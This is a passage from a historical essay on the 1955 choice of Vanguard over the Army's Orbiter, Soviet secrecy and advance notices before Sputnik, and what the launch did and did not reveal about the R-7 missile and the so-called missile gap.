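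The Army did not accept the result. In a memorandum of 15 August, Major General Leslie Simon argued that Orbiter could make its first orbital attempt in January 1957, by which time the Soviet Union might be ready too, and that the Viking plan would probably miss the IGY deadline. Quarles asked the committee to reconsider. At the second hearing, the laboratory cut its satellite to 21.5 pounds to allow for a different third stage and promised a launch within eighteen months. Milton Rosen, its rocket specialist, privately believed the work would take thirty months, but later explained that he gave way because the Army was confidently promising eighteen. The committee kept to its decision.

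### Did overflight decide the matter?

Many accounts attribute the choice to the Viking's peaceful appearance. Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch* credits the Navy alone with presenting science as a peaceful activity with few military connections. In 1985 the historian Walter McDougall took this further, using declassified Council papers to show that the administration wanted a scientific satellite to establish freedom of space. He suggested that this aim had heavily influenced the Stewart Committee and perhaps settled its decision in advance. On that view, Orbiter had little chance because launching a satellite on a ballistic missile would have set a poor precedent.

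Michael Neufeld, another historian, tested the idea against the committee's papers and newly declassified minutes, and concluded that overflight had little or no influence on the choice. His strongest evidence is that Quarles almost overturned the decision. On 16 August 1955, in his own Research and Development Policy Committee, Quarles argued for a joint programme in which an Army launcher would put the Navy's satellite into orbit. This was the combination Furnas and his colleagues had wanted but thought impossible.

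This is strong evidence, because few people cared more about freedom of space than Quarles, who had written the policy. He would hardly have proposed an Army rocket if he had thought that putting the satellite on a missile would ruin the precedent. The closeness of the vote also counts against McDougall. It would be odd for a prearranged outcome to depend on one man's illness and two colleagues who deferred to the others.

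Neufeld's findings do not rule out that appearances mattered. During the debate, the laboratory's supporters argued that military and scientific projects should be kept as separate as possible. NASA's historians thought that these members also expected a laboratory staffed by civilians to make the project seem less military, although none of them said so outright. A scientist could want that out of distaste for weapons work, or to reassure colleagues abroad, without knowing anything about spy satellites.

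Other explanations for the Redstone's loss are weaker. The committee had known from the start that the guidance and control of any satellite launcher would be secret, so classification gave it little reason to prefer one launcher over the other. Many scientists outside the Pentagon nevertheless assumed that the Redstone lost because it was secret and the IGY was supposed to share its information. Stewart admitted privately in 1960 that some members disliked using a rocket descended from a Nazi weapon and built by German engineers, but he said this had little bearing on the result. He had been on the losing side and had no obvious reason to protect the winners, and American scientists had already been flying instruments on captured V-2s for years. A National Academy official blamed von Braun's "lousy presentation", which surprised people who knew how well he usually spoke.

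Interservice rivalry has better support, since Furnas described it in print within three weeks of Sputnik. It explains why the committee had to choose between two complete packages, but not why the members chose the Navy's, a decision Furnas called a toss-up. The majority seem to have preferred the Navy's instruments, tracking and prospects for later development, and to have believed rather too readily that its rocket would be finished on time.

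### Keeping out of the missiles' way

Officials may have wanted to keep the satellite separate from missiles so that other countries would see it as a scientific project, or so that it would not take engines, engineers or launch pads from the missile programmes. These aims are easy to confuse because both favoured a separate rocket. Time's *Why It Failed to Live Up to Its Name*, published just after Sputnik, mentions both but calls protecting the missile programme the "main reason". NSC 5520 was still secret, so the article could not weigh overflight. But the official papers support its point about missiles. NSC 5520 had already ruled out interference with the missile programmes, and the Pentagon repeated the rule when it gave the project to the Navy.

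Vanguard's treatment at Cape Canaveral, the Air Force missile range in Florida, shows that avoiding delays to missiles mattered more in practice than making the satellite look civilian. Concern for appearances was a good reason to launch elsewhere, but the government sent Vanguard to the range. *Creating a Home on the Range* describes it as a "no-priority" programme there, behind all the weapons. Vanguard's managers asked to share the Redstone launch site, but the Army replied that its firing schedule was too full. Vanguard instead shared a blockhouse, the protected control room beside a launch pad, with the Thor, a new intermediate-range missile. Major General Donald Yates, who commanded the range, let Vanguard's managers tap the Thor's water main only after they assured him that it would not delay the missile.

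Keeping satellites separate from missiles was also useful in public. Five days after Sputnik, Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that satellites and missiles were "related only indirectly". The next day, according to the National Security Council (1957) minutes of 10 October, Quarles said that the American programme used its own rockets, while the Soviet one had always been part of the missile effort. This fairly described Vanguard, but not the first American satellite to reach orbit.

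### The Army's satellite flies first

The Army still wanted to launch a satellite, and in April 1956 it offered its rockets as a backup for Vanguard. In May the Stewart Committee replied that Vanguard had no serious difficulties. The Army was to make no plans to launch scientific satellites with the Redstone or with its newer missile, the Jupiter. It could keep testing the nose cones that protect warheads during re-entry, and for this it used the Jupiter C, a Redstone with solid-fuel upper stages like those planned for Orbiter. Flights began in September 1956. The third solved the nose-cone problem, leaving the Army with several spare rockets that needed little more than a live fourth stage to launch a satellite.

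The Pentagon changed its mind after the Soviet Union launched its second satellite on 3 November 1957, and within a week it told the Army to prepare a launch. Vanguard still had the first try. Because the United States had promised an open programme, reporters were watching when a countdown was delayed early in December. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, asked whether future launches could go unannounced until they had succeeded. Quarles replied that this would require changing the fundamental purposes of the scientific programme. The Soviet government, by contrast, had announced Sputnik only once it was in orbit.

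On 6 December the Vanguard rocket rose about four feet, lost thrust, fell back onto the pad and exploded. Its small satellite landed clear of the fire with its radio still transmitting.

Six weeks later, the government gave up the rule that had ranked the scientific satellites below missiles. S. Everett Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* records that on 22 January 1958 the National Security Council put Vanguard and the Jupiter C satellites on the same priority list as Atlas and the other main ballistic missiles, replacing any conflicting part of NSC 5520. The higher priority did not last. In March 1959, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting*, the defense secretary recommended taking the two scientific programmes off the list and adding three others, including a reconnaissance satellite called Sentry.

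The Army launched Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958 on a Jupiter C, a rocket derived from a missile, with upper stages from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had helped to design Orbiter. The satellite passed only the purpose and payload tests for a civilian satellite, because it was part of the IGY and carried the radiation detector that led to the discovery of the belts around the Earth. The government still counted it as an IGY satellite. General Simon's calculations of payload and altitude, which had failed to persuade the committee in 1955, proved almost exactly right.

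Vanguard 1 followed on 17 March 1958, thirty months after the Navy got the job, as Rosen had first estimated. It weighed about 3.2 pounds, less than the 5-pound Orbiter satellite that the committee had thought too small for much scientific use. A full-sized Vanguard satellite did not reach orbit until February 1959, after the IGY had ended.

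## How the Soviet Union announced a satellite and hid its makers

More than two years before the launch of Sputnik 1, Soviet scientists said publicly that their country would launch a satellite. They repeated this at conferences, in magazines and to American reporters, but the launch still astonished most people in the West. Until the summer of 1957, the scientists had given outsiders almost no information they could use to check the claim.

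To check an announcement like this before the launch, an outsider would want to know which rocket would carry the satellite, how much the satellite weighed and how far the work had got. After the launch, the radio frequencies and a rough orbit are enough to confirm that the satellite is there. A government that publishes only the frequencies therefore lets everyone confirm a success without letting them predict it.

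### The men who spoke and the men who built

The public spokesmen came from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In the autumn of 1954 the Academy set up a commission on "interplanetary communications" (space travel) under Leonid Sedov, a specialist in gas dynamics. The commission collected ideas for experiments, but Siddiqi finds that it had very little influence over decisions and that none of its members had direct contact with the missile programme. Bulkeley describes a less complete separation, naming as Sedov's deputy Mikhail Tikhonravov, a military rocket engineer who wrote the main Soviet study of satellites.

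Bardin's IGY committee was even further removed from the work. Bulkeley found no trace of any activity by the committee's working group on rockets and satellites. In January 1958, after two Sputniks had been launched, Bardin signed a version of the Soviet IGY programme that mentioned neither rockets nor satellites.

Korolev's missile bureau built the satellite, and he wanted publicity for it. According to The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*, he told his fellow chief designers in July 1956 that major scientists, rather than anyone working on the satellite, should report on it at international conferences. Bardin, who had to do some of this reporting, complained to the party leadership about the secrecy rules, and the government reluctantly let him and a few others speak in very general terms. Another committee member, the meteorologist Evgenii Fedorov, decided which articles about the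 satellite could be published, although he too knew very little about the project.

Foreigners could easily mistake the spokesmen for the people in charge. Sixty years after the launch, Ryan and Keeley (2017) still called Sedov "the lead scientist in the Soviet program" in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal.

### How the Americans set the Soviet timetable

The Soviet government ordered the R-7 on 20 May 1954. Six days later Korolev sent Tikhonravov's study to Dmitri Ustinov, the armaments minister, along with material on American work, and suggested that the new missile would soon make a satellite possible. Harford points out in *Korolev's Triple Play* that even in this secret letter Korolev called the missile only a "new article". Officials had already struck a satellite out of one of his draft decrees. This time the premier, Georgy Malenkov, allowed some theoretical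 research, but nobody had permission to build a satellite.

On 16 April 1955 a Moscow evening newspaper announced the existence of Sedov's commission. The New York Times and the Washington Post reported the story, and the CIA discussed it in its next top-secret estimate. Siddiqi (2017) writes in *Sputnik remembered* that this attention was mistaken, because the Soviet Union had no plan to launch a satellite at the time. He thinks anxiety about a Soviet launch was one factor, though not the main one, in the American decision to announce a satellite on 29 July.

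Sedov was in Copenhagen for a congress on spaceflight when the American news arrived. On 2 August he invited about fifty journalists to the Soviet embassy and told them the Soviet Union could launch a satellite within two years, and that it could be larger than the American one. He would not name a date. He was probably following instructions. A photograph published by NASA, taken shortly after the American announcement, shows him and a colleague beside two men from Soviet State Security.

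The project he described did not yet exist. Three days later Korolev and two senior officials, Mikhail Khrunichev and Vasily Riabikov, wrote a top-secret letter to Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, and Nikolai Bulganin, the new premier. *Note of M. V. Khrunichev, V. M. Riabikov, and S. P. Korolev* (1955) begins with American press reports of a small satellite planned for 1957–58, before explaining that Soviet rockets could launch one too and asking for permission to do so during the IGY. The party leadership agreed on 8 August, according to Wikipedia's *Sputnik 1*. Korolev had lobbied unsuccessfully for more than a year, but the American announcement led to approval within ten days.

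The leaders found it harder to agree on what to tell the public. The same three men drafted a statement for the news agency TASS, but a meeting on 18 August judged it "unacceptable" and ordered a new draft, according to notes to the leadership's decree in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Sedov had told the world's press about a Soviet satellite sixteen days before the meeting.

Korolev settled the practical details at two meetings on 30 August. Riabikov chaired the first, at the Military-Industrial Commission, which ran the defence industry. Colonel Aleksandr Mrykin, who oversaw the army's missile purchases, said that nobody should consider a satellite until the R-7 had finished its tests. But Korolev had the support of Mstislav Keldysh, an influential applied mathematician, and Riabikov let him have an R-7 for a modest satellite. Korolev also wanted to send probes to the Moon, but got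 no approval for them.

The second meeting was at the Academy of Sciences. Korolev told the scientists that he hoped to begin launching satellites, the Soviet Union's contribution to the IGY, between April and July 1957, before the IGY began. He chose these dates because the Americans had promised to launch during the IGY, so a satellite sent up just before it would be certain to come first. The Academy put Keldysh in charge of a commission to run the scientific side, with Korolev and Tikhonravov as his deputies.

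### Object D and the simple satellite

The formal decree followed on 30 January 1956. It approved Object D, a satellite of 1,000 to 1,400 kilograms, including 200 to 300 kilograms of scientific instruments, for launch in 1957. Object D would weigh at least a hundred times as much as the satellite the Vanguard team was planning. Keldysh consulted many of the country's best-known scientists about the experiments, which were to cover the ionosphere, cosmic rays, the Earth's magnetic field and the Sun. Five industrial ministries and the Academy took part in the research programme.

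Object D soon fell behind schedule. Suppliers delivered parts that did not match the specifications, and the Academy was slow to send Korolev's bureau the dimensions of its equipment. On 14 September Keldysh told the Academy's governing body that the radio industry was working sluggishly on the satellite. He ended by saying that "we all want our satellite to fly earlier than the Americans'", an argument that had little to do with geophysics.

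Another problem was that the R-7's engines had a specific impulse of only 304 seconds in ground tests, when engineers had expected 309 or 310. Specific impulse measures how much push an engine gets from each kilogram of propellant, and the speed a rocket gains is proportional to it. The shortfall was less than 2%, but it would leave the rocket more than 100 metres per second short of orbital speed. The quickest remedy was to carry less weight. At the end of November Tikhonravov asked Korolev, "What if we make the satellite a little lighter?" and suggested 30 kilograms or so.

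Korolev also believed the Americans had already tried to launch a satellite. On 5 January 1957 he wrote to the government that they had secretly fired a three-stage missile from Florida the previous September with a satellite on board, had failed, and would try again within months. The flight was real, but it was the first of the Army's Jupiter C nose-cone tests, and according to The Space Review its top stage was a dummy loaded with sand.

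Korolev's mistake was understandable. He knew from printed reports that the rocket had flown exceptionally far, but American launchers were classified, so a foreign engineer could easily misinterpret a secret flight.

He now asked to launch two satellites between April and June. Each would weigh 40 to 50 kilograms and carry little more than a radio transmitter and enough batteries for ten days. Keldysh at first opposed the change, which made his experiments a lower priority. On 15 February the Council of Ministers approved two "simple satellites" of about 100 kilograms, on condition that the R-7 first made one or two successful flights. It postponed Object D to April 1958.

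The first of them, PS-1, became Sputnik 1. It was a polished aluminium-alloy sphere 58 centimetres across, filled with nitrogen and fitted with four long aerials. The power supply weighed 51 kilograms, more than half the total. Two transmitters sent short beeps, whose length changed if the temperature or pressure inside went out of range. Korolev had had to wait for dozens of outside suppliers with Object D, so he had his own bureau make almost all of PS-1 and used only two outside suppliers.

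The R-7's early failures ruined the plan to launch a satellite before the IGY. Even after the missile first succeeded in August, members of the State Commission overseeing the tests argued fiercely against using one for a satellite. Korolev had a technical argument for the launch. The dummy warheads were breaking up on re-entry, and a satellite launch would let engineers study the rocket's powered flight while they investigated. He finally proposed asking the party leadership whether the country wanted to be first into space. The members gave way because none of them wanted to be blamed for a wrong answer.

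### What the advance notices contained

The public heard about none of these decisions when the government made them. What Soviet spokesmen did publish is scattered through the accounts of Siddiqi, Bulkeley, Harford and The Space Review:

| Date | What the notice contained | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 April 1955 | The new commission would organise work on "an automatic laboratory for scientific research in space" | That the commission had no authority to build anything |
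| 2 August 1955 | Sedov expected a Soviet satellite in the "comparatively near future" | The launcher, the date, and whether it would be part of the IGY |
| 11 September 1956 | Bardin told CSAGI in Barcelona that the Soviet IGY programme would include satellites | All details of the satellites |
| 2 and 11 June 1957 | The New York Times quoted Aleksandr Nesmeyanov, president of the Academy, who said the rockets and instruments were ready and a launch would come "within the next few months" | The exact date and the type of rocket |
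| June 1957 | Bardin's committee sent CSAGI a written outline of its rocket and satellite programme | Launch sites, tracking systems and instruments |
| 20 June 1957 | Fedorov promised a launch before the end of 1958, early in the morning, into an orbit of 190 by 480 kilometres | The real plan, which was quite different |
| June to August 1957 | The magazine Radio gave the frequencies, about 20 and 40 megahertz, and explained how to receive the signals | The date, the launcher and the satellite's design |
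| 17 September 1957 | Korolev said in a Moscow speech that both countries would launch satellites "in the nearest future" | His own job |
| 30 September 1957 | Sergei Poloskov told a conference in Washington that the launch was near, and gave the frequencies | The date |

American scientists had tried hard to learn more. Berkner arranged a special session on satellites at Barcelona partly to get the Russians to talk. The Soviet committee asked for visas for two physicists who worked on the upper atmosphere, Poloskov and Boris Mirtov, but neither came, and Bardin's small delegation could not discuss the subject. When the written outline arrived the following June, Richard Porter, who chaired the American panel on IGY satellites, listed on his copy twelve things the Americans had disclosed and the Russians had not.

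The articles in Radio were much more specific because the Soviet Union had few professional observation posts, and Korolev needed amateurs from the Baltic to eastern Siberia to listen for the satellite and report to Moscow. Each issue had a circulation of about 200,000. Anyone abroad who read Russian could have learned how to tune in, but Bulkeley finds that Western observers of the Soviet Union missed the articles.

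The Washington conference brought together IGY rocket and satellite specialists from seven countries and gave the Americans another chance to ask about the Soviet satellite. NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3* describes a stir in the room on the first day when Poloskov used a phrase that translated literally as "now, on the eve of the first artificial earth satellite". The frequencies he gave caused another stir, because American tracking stations could not receive them without alterations. Newell explained that the work would take time and money, and asked when the launch would be. Poloskov avoided this and several similar questions so skilfully that the delegates roared with laughter, and he eventually joined in. He may not have known the answer, since the State Commission had set the date in secret ten days earlier and was about to change it.

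### Why so few people believed it

Most Americans had not heard the warnings or had forgotten them. NASA's historians write that Americans knew the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb sooner than expected and had claimed a successful ICBM test in August 1957, but that neither fact had made much impression. The historians doubt that official warnings would have made more of one. The first reactions to Sputnik were consistent with this view. A Newsweek correspondent in Boston reported "massive indifference" the next day, and the alarm took several days to spread.

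The historians also blame a "myth of American superiority" in science and technology. Many people probably assumed that the Soviet Union was backward, which would help explain the shock that followed. But the historians made this judgement after the event, and people who paid no attention to the subject may not have had a firm opinion about it.

The New York Times put Nesmeyanov's claim on its front page on 2 June 1957, but Soviet spokesmen contradicted each other. Nine days after that story, the paper reported that a launch was a few months away, and another nine days later it ran the headline "Soviet to Launch First 'Moon' in '58". An editor could not tell which spokesman was better informed, and neither was in charge of the project.

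Scientists were divided. Porter was convinced during the Washington conference that a launch was imminent. Others on the American side knew that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite but, according to NASA, had been as willing as the public to discount its claims. The vagueness of the Soviet statements explains their doubts better than it explains the public's, because they had read the statements closely and could see how much was missing.

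Intelligence officers took the Soviet programme more seriously than anyone else, and Ryan and Keeley trace their warnings through the classified papers. In December 1955 the officers estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they brought the date forward to 1957. In April, CIA analysts saw signs that the Soviets were preparing for a launch, but could not tell whether it would be a missile or a satellite. By July they had a report that a Soviet scientist had said it would go up "this September or October".

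The CIA now introduces these papers by stating that its analysts reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent, but their warning was less firm than that. On 5 July the agency's director, Allen Dulles, wrote to Quarles that information about the timing was "very sketchy" and that his analysts had too little evidence to give a probability. A report of 30 September suggested that a launch was not close, because a Soviet scientist had said the satellite was still being tested.

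The analysts had good grounds for judging Soviet capabilities, but much weaker grounds for predicting what the Soviet Union would do and when. Reviewers acknowledged this in a 1958 CIA review, writing that the agency had been proud of its estimate for 1957, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite".

Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, gave a different account in an interview years later. She said her office had known by May 1957 that the launch would come between 20 September and 4 October. She asked Colonel Jack White, who headed a committee of intelligence agencies, to circulate the information. By her account, he refused because it came from Soviet sources, telling her, "I don't believe anything the Soviets say". She bet him a case of champagne and won. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave a launch date, so Page's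 office may have learned it later than she remembered, but her story is the most direct evidence that an official dismissed the warnings as propaganda.

White's suspicion had some basis. In 1955 Sedov had announced a satellite that his government had not approved, and Fedorov's orbit was wrong. In April 1956 the CIA heard that Sedov had said the Soviet satellites might not be ready during the IGY, and its analysts could not decide whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax. Distrust of these statements was often justified, but it was a mistake to conclude that there was no satellite. The people who made the statements did not control the project, so what they said was poor evidence either way.

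For almost two years, the U.S. government's own estimates had credited the Soviet Union with the ability to launch a satellite, so belief in Soviet backwardness does not explain the government's response. Eisenhower had seen the warnings and did not think that coming second would matter much. Few people outside his circle could have known about the warnings. CIA officials briefed a handful of senior members of Congress, but the records of their 1956–57 sessions on Soviet missiles with two committees do not mention the satellite estimate. After the launch, a congressman from Ohio unfairly accused the agency of being "asleep at the switch", but he had almost certainly never received a briefing.

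### Launch first, announce afterwards

On 20 September 1957 the State Commission chose 6 October for the launch and decided to announce it only after the satellite had completed its first orbit. Riabikov wrote the announcement three days later. A top-secret report to the party's Central Committee on 24 September said that scientists had designed the satellites around the R-7 (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1957), but Riabikov's public text mentioned only a "carrier rocket".

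Korolev then misread the Americans again. An American paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" was scheduled for the Washington conference on 6 October, and he suspected that the United States would launch a satellite to coincide with it. The KGB assured him that it would not, but he did not believe this and brought the launch forward to 4 October.

The flight nearly failed. Some engines were slow to fire, which almost caused an automatic shutdown on the pad. Sixteen seconds after lift-off, a system that balanced the flow from the fuel tanks broke down, and the main engine stopped a second early. This left the top of the orbit about 80 kilometres lower than planned. When a station in Kamchatka picked up the first beeps, Korolev told his colleagues not to celebrate until they had heard the satellite come round again. Riabikov waited for a second orbit before he telephoned Khrushchev, who congratulated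 the engineers and, in his own words, "calmly went to bed".

That evening in Washington, the conference delegates were at a reception in the Soviet embassy when a New York Times reporter learned of the launch by telephone. He whispered the news to Porter. Berkner clapped his hands for silence and congratulated the Soviet scientists, some of whom had declined all week to say when the launch would happen.

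Pravda printed Riabikov's announcement on 5 October in a column partway down the front page, under the heading "Tass Report". He credited the satellite to research institutes and design bureaus without naming any. The next day, after seeing the reaction abroad, the editors gave the story almost the whole page. Since they could not interview the designers, they led with praise from Kaplan, the chairman of the American IGY committee.

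Secrecy about the designers became stricter after their success. Tikhonravov and others had published under their own names until then, but new histories of Soviet rocketry now omitted their names. Newspapers called Korolev the "Chief Designer" and Keldysh the "Chief Theoretician". An encyclopaedia listed Korolev as the head of a laboratory in an unspecified engineering institute. When he wrote about space for Pravda that December, he had to sign as "Professor K. Sergeyev". Khrushchev promised that the public would learn the designers' names one day, but Oleg Ivanovskii, the deputy lead designer of Sputnik 1, was still using a pen name for his memoirs in 1982.

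Announcing launches afterwards also made failures easy to hide. The first attempt to launch Object D, on 27 April 1958, ended when the rocket failed at an altitude of 12 to 15 kilometres. Ivanovskii told Harford that the pilots who searched the desert for the wreckage were not allowed to know what they were looking for. They were ordered to report anything unusual and not to "attract the camels". The backup satellite reached orbit on 15 May, and the Soviet government announced it as Sputnik 3.

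## What Sputnik revealed about Soviet missiles

Less than six weeks before Sputnik, the Soviet government announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM, and many people abroad doubted it. Although Sputnik was a scientific project, its launch made the claim much harder to doubt. It also led many people to believe things about Soviet weapons that were not yet true.

### The missile announcement of August 1957

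The first R-7 caught fire in the tail on 15 May and flew for less than two minutes. In June engineers tried three times to launch the second, which never left the pad, and on 12 July the third broke up after 33 seconds. On 21 August a fourth flew 6,500 kilometres to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific coast, but its dummy warhead disintegrated about 10 kilometres above the target. According to Siddiqi (2007), in *Iskusstvennyy sputnik zemli*, some 500 men spent almost a week collecting the pieces.

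The State Commission wrote its public statement after the search party returned, so its members knew that the warhead had broken up. The statement, which TASS published on 27 August, did not mention this. It claimed that the missile had "hit the assigned region" and that the Soviet Union could now reach any part of the globe without using bombers. *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*, a Russian web page from the Presidential Library, still says that the dummy warhead hit its target with precision.

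The Soviet government rarely publicised military successes, and historians are not sure why it did so this time. Some Western analysts assumed the message was meant for the Americans, who were then negotiating over armaments in London. Siddiqi thinks Khrushchev was just as likely to have been answering officials at home who disliked how he was moving money from conventional forces to missiles.

Accounts of the foreign reaction to the statement differ. Siddiqi wrote in an earlier essay that it attracted little attention, and RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile* says the same. Siddiqi's more detailed 2007 article describes a wide discussion with divided opinions. British defence officials, including the head of the Royal Air Force, openly doubted that Soviet engineers had mastered the technology. So did Wilber Brucker, the US Army secretary. John Foster Dulles had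 no reason to disbelieve the claim, but did not think the test had changed the balance of power. People who followed the subject seem to have noticed the statement and discounted it.

There was some reason to doubt the Soviet claim about the missile test, because the public could not check it. On 9 October Eisenhower reminded reporters that Moscow had not invited the United States to watch the test, and added that the Soviets could make a target area any size they liked.

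### From an orbit to a missile's range

Anyone with a suitable radio could confirm that Sputnik was there. The New York Times reported in its first headline that trackers had already followed the satellite across the United States four times. They could work out its speed from its orbit, and use the speed to infer something about the rocket that launched it.

Once its engines stop, a missile's warhead follows part of an ellipse around the Earth's centre. For any given range, one such path needs less speed than all the others, and engineers call it the minimum-energy trajectory. If we ignore the air and the Earth's rotation, and treat the engines as stopping near the ground, the speed it needs is

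v = √[(GM/R) × 2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))]

where R is the Earth's radius and φ is the angle between the launch site and the target, measured at the Earth's centre. The R-7's planned range of about 8,000 kilometres corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees and a speed of 6.8 kilometres per second. A circular orbit at 200 kilometres needs 7.8.

For targets closer to the far side of the world, φ approaches 180 degrees and the speed needed rises to 7.9 kilometres per second, which is also the speed of an orbit just above the ground. Considering speed alone, a rocket that can put a load into low orbit can throw roughly the same load almost anywhere on Earth, or a heavier one over a shorter distance.

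Without gravity or air resistance, a rocket would gain a speed of u ln(m₀/m₁), where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at lift-off and m₁ is its mass when the engines stop. The R-7 weighed about 270 tonnes at lift-off, so a few tonnes of payload hardly affected m₀ but greatly increased m₁. Korolev's engineers had measured a specific impulse of 304 seconds, which makes u just under 3 kilometres per second. An R-7 that needed to gain 1 kilometre per second less speed could therefore be about 40% heavier when its engines stopped.

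Most of that final mass was the rocket itself. The central section of the R-7, which went into orbit along with the satellite, weighed about 6.5 tonnes empty, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Adding each satellite's mass to this figure, increasing the total by 40% and subtracting the rocket again gives a rough estimate of the equivalent warhead:

| Satellite | Launch | Mass | Load the same rocket could throw 8,000 km |
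| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sputnik 1 | 4 October 1957 | 84 kg | about 2.7 tonnes |
| Sputnik 2 | 3 November 1957 | 508 kg | about 3.3 tonnes |
| Sputnik 3 | 15 May 1958 | 1,327 kg | about 4.4 tonnes |

The actual warhead weighed about 5.5 tonnes, so even Sputnik 3 did not use the rocket's full lifting power. The R-7 was so powerful because its designers started work before anyone knew how heavy a Soviet hydrogen bomb would be. Harford quotes Roald Sagdeev, who later headed the Soviet Space Research Institute, as saying that the designers planned for the worst case and ended up with much more lifting power than the weapon needed.

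Outsiders could not have made this estimate in October 1957, because they did not know the rocket's empty weight. They could not easily check the satellite's weight either, since a light satellite and a heavy one follow the same orbit if they start at the same speed and height. Tracking confirmed the speed, but the West depended on the Soviet announcement for the weight of 84 kilograms. On 10 October, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that a vice-president of the Soviet Academy had suggested to Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, that someone in America had misplaced a decimal point. The Council seemed content with the CIA's figure of 165 to 185 pounds, which was correct.

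Harford writes that Sputnik 3 removed any doubt that the Soviet Union would soon be able to send an ICBM to the United States. The Manchester Guardian concluded from the satellite's long list of instruments that its purpose was strictly scientific. These judgements are compatible, because the satellite's weight was evidence of what the rocket could do, whatever the satellite was for.

### What the launch left unproved

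The launch did not show that the R-7 was accurate. Korolev's September 1956 report on Object D, reprinted in Nebraska Studies' *Reporting the Space Race*, allowed for an error of 20 metres per second in the final speed. An error of that size would change the satellite's orbit only a little, but it would put a warhead about 85 kilometres off target. On an 8,000-kilometre trajectory, each metre per second of error moves the point of impact by more than 4 kilometres.

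The Sputnik 1 launch did not test all of the missile's guidance, because engineers had removed the 300-kilogram radio system to launch the satellite. In the ICBM version, this system used signals from two ground stations to compare the rocket's path with the planned one, and corrected its speed and direction at the end of powered flight. RussianSpaceWeb gives the finished missile an accuracy of 2.5 to 5 kilometres, which was good enough to destroy a city with a warhead of 3 to 5 megatons.

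Sputnik also revealed nothing about re-entry, which was the R-7's worst problem at the time. At 6.8 kilometres per second, each kilogram of a warhead carries more than five times the energy that a kilogram of TNT releases, and the air turns much of this into heat. The R-7's second successful flight, on 7 September, lost its dummy warhead, as the first had. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the warhead had apparently collided with the rocket when they separated. No R-7 warhead reached the ground intact until 29 March 1958, so when the rocket launched Sputnik 1 almost six months earlier, the Soviet Union could not yet use it to deliver a bomb.

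The Americans were ahead on this problem. The Army had already solved it with its Jupiter C flights, though for a shorter-range missile. A photograph published by NASA shows Eisenhower displaying one of the nose cones on national television.

No one could tell from a satellite how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how quickly it could fire them. The R-7 took about two hours to prepare and did not officially enter service until 20 January 1960.

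### The Council's assessment

The CIA later said its analysts had warned before Sputnik's launch that a Soviet satellite would foreshadow ICBMs capable of reaching the United States.

When the National Security Council met on 10 October, Allen Dulles described the launch as part of "a trilogy of propaganda moves", with the ICBM announcement and the recent test of a large hydrogen bomb on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. Khrushchev had also been saying that military aircraft belonged in museums. Dulles took this seriously enough to mention that American intelligence had counted fewer Soviet heavy bombers than expected. The Soviet Union might have been giving them up in favour of missiles, but analysts had not reached a conclusion.

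In his military assessment, Quarles said Soviet competence in long-range rocketry was "even more advanced" than the United States had believed. Harold Stassen, the president's adviser on disarmament, said diplomats at the United Nations were beginning to see that the basic situation had not changed, since each side could still annihilate the other. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned against hysteria.

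The declassified minutes record no discussion of whether Soviet warheads could survive re-entry or hit a target. Eisenhower had raised accuracy in public the day before, telling reporters that Sputnik proved "a very powerful thrust" but that nobody could judge a missile's usefulness in war without knowing how accurate it was. His answer summarized the evidence well, but a president trying to calm the public would also have given it, and reporters kept questioning him.

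In private he did not dismiss the effect on public opinion. Later in the meeting, according to a fuller copy of the National Security Council minutes, he stressed the political and psychological advantage of being first with a long-range missile. When the missile programme began, the Council had agreed that this advantage was perhaps even more important than the military one. But he did not order a crash programme. The Council kept two competing intermediate-range missiles, Thor and Jupiter, until one had flown successfully, and told the Pentagon to keep studying whether a single organisation like the wartime Manhattan Project should take over.

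### The missile gap

On 7 October the Manchester Guardian wrote that the Russians could now build missiles capable of hitting any chosen target in the world and had clearly established a great lead. Harford calls this one of the earliest inaccurate predictions of a "missile gap", the supposed Soviet superiority in long-range missiles that became an issue in the 1960 American presidential election.

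Many Americans apparently believed that the Soviet Union led in missiles without being very frightened by it. According to the magazine American Heritage, Gallup found that half of Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958 more than a third thought it could destroy most American cities within hours. But in October 1958 Donald Michael, a social psychologist, told a seminar in Washington that the trauma had been among officials there, not the general public. He cited a survey in which only 13% said the United States had fallen dangerously behind. Another 36% in the same survey, reported in the Nebraska Studies collection, said it was behind but would catch up, which brings the total who thought it was behind to 49%, almost exactly Gallup's half.

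The fear about American cities was mistaken when the pollsters recorded it. In early 1958 the Soviet Union had no ICBMs in service, and perhaps had not yet landed a single test warhead intact. The R-7 force it eventually built was tiny. RussianSpaceWeb lists six launch pads, two at Tyuratam, where Sputnik had taken off, and four at Plesetsk in northern Russia. Six missiles could have killed millions of people, but not destroyed most American cities.

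The Soviet Union later built a large missile force with a different rocket, the R-16. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* calls it the first practical Soviet ICBM and puts the number in service at about 200 by early 1966. It also describes how an American reconnaissance satellite photographed several R-16s in the open that year, clearly enough for analysts to measure them. By then the United States could examine Soviet missiles directly instead of drawing conclusions about them from Soviet space launches.

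### How far the disclosure was unintended

Korolev wanted from the start for the launch to make an impression. In July 1955 he wrote on Tikhonravov's latest study that a satellite would have "enormous political significance" as evidence of the country's technology. He was arguing that it would bring prestige and did not claim that it would frighten the Americans.

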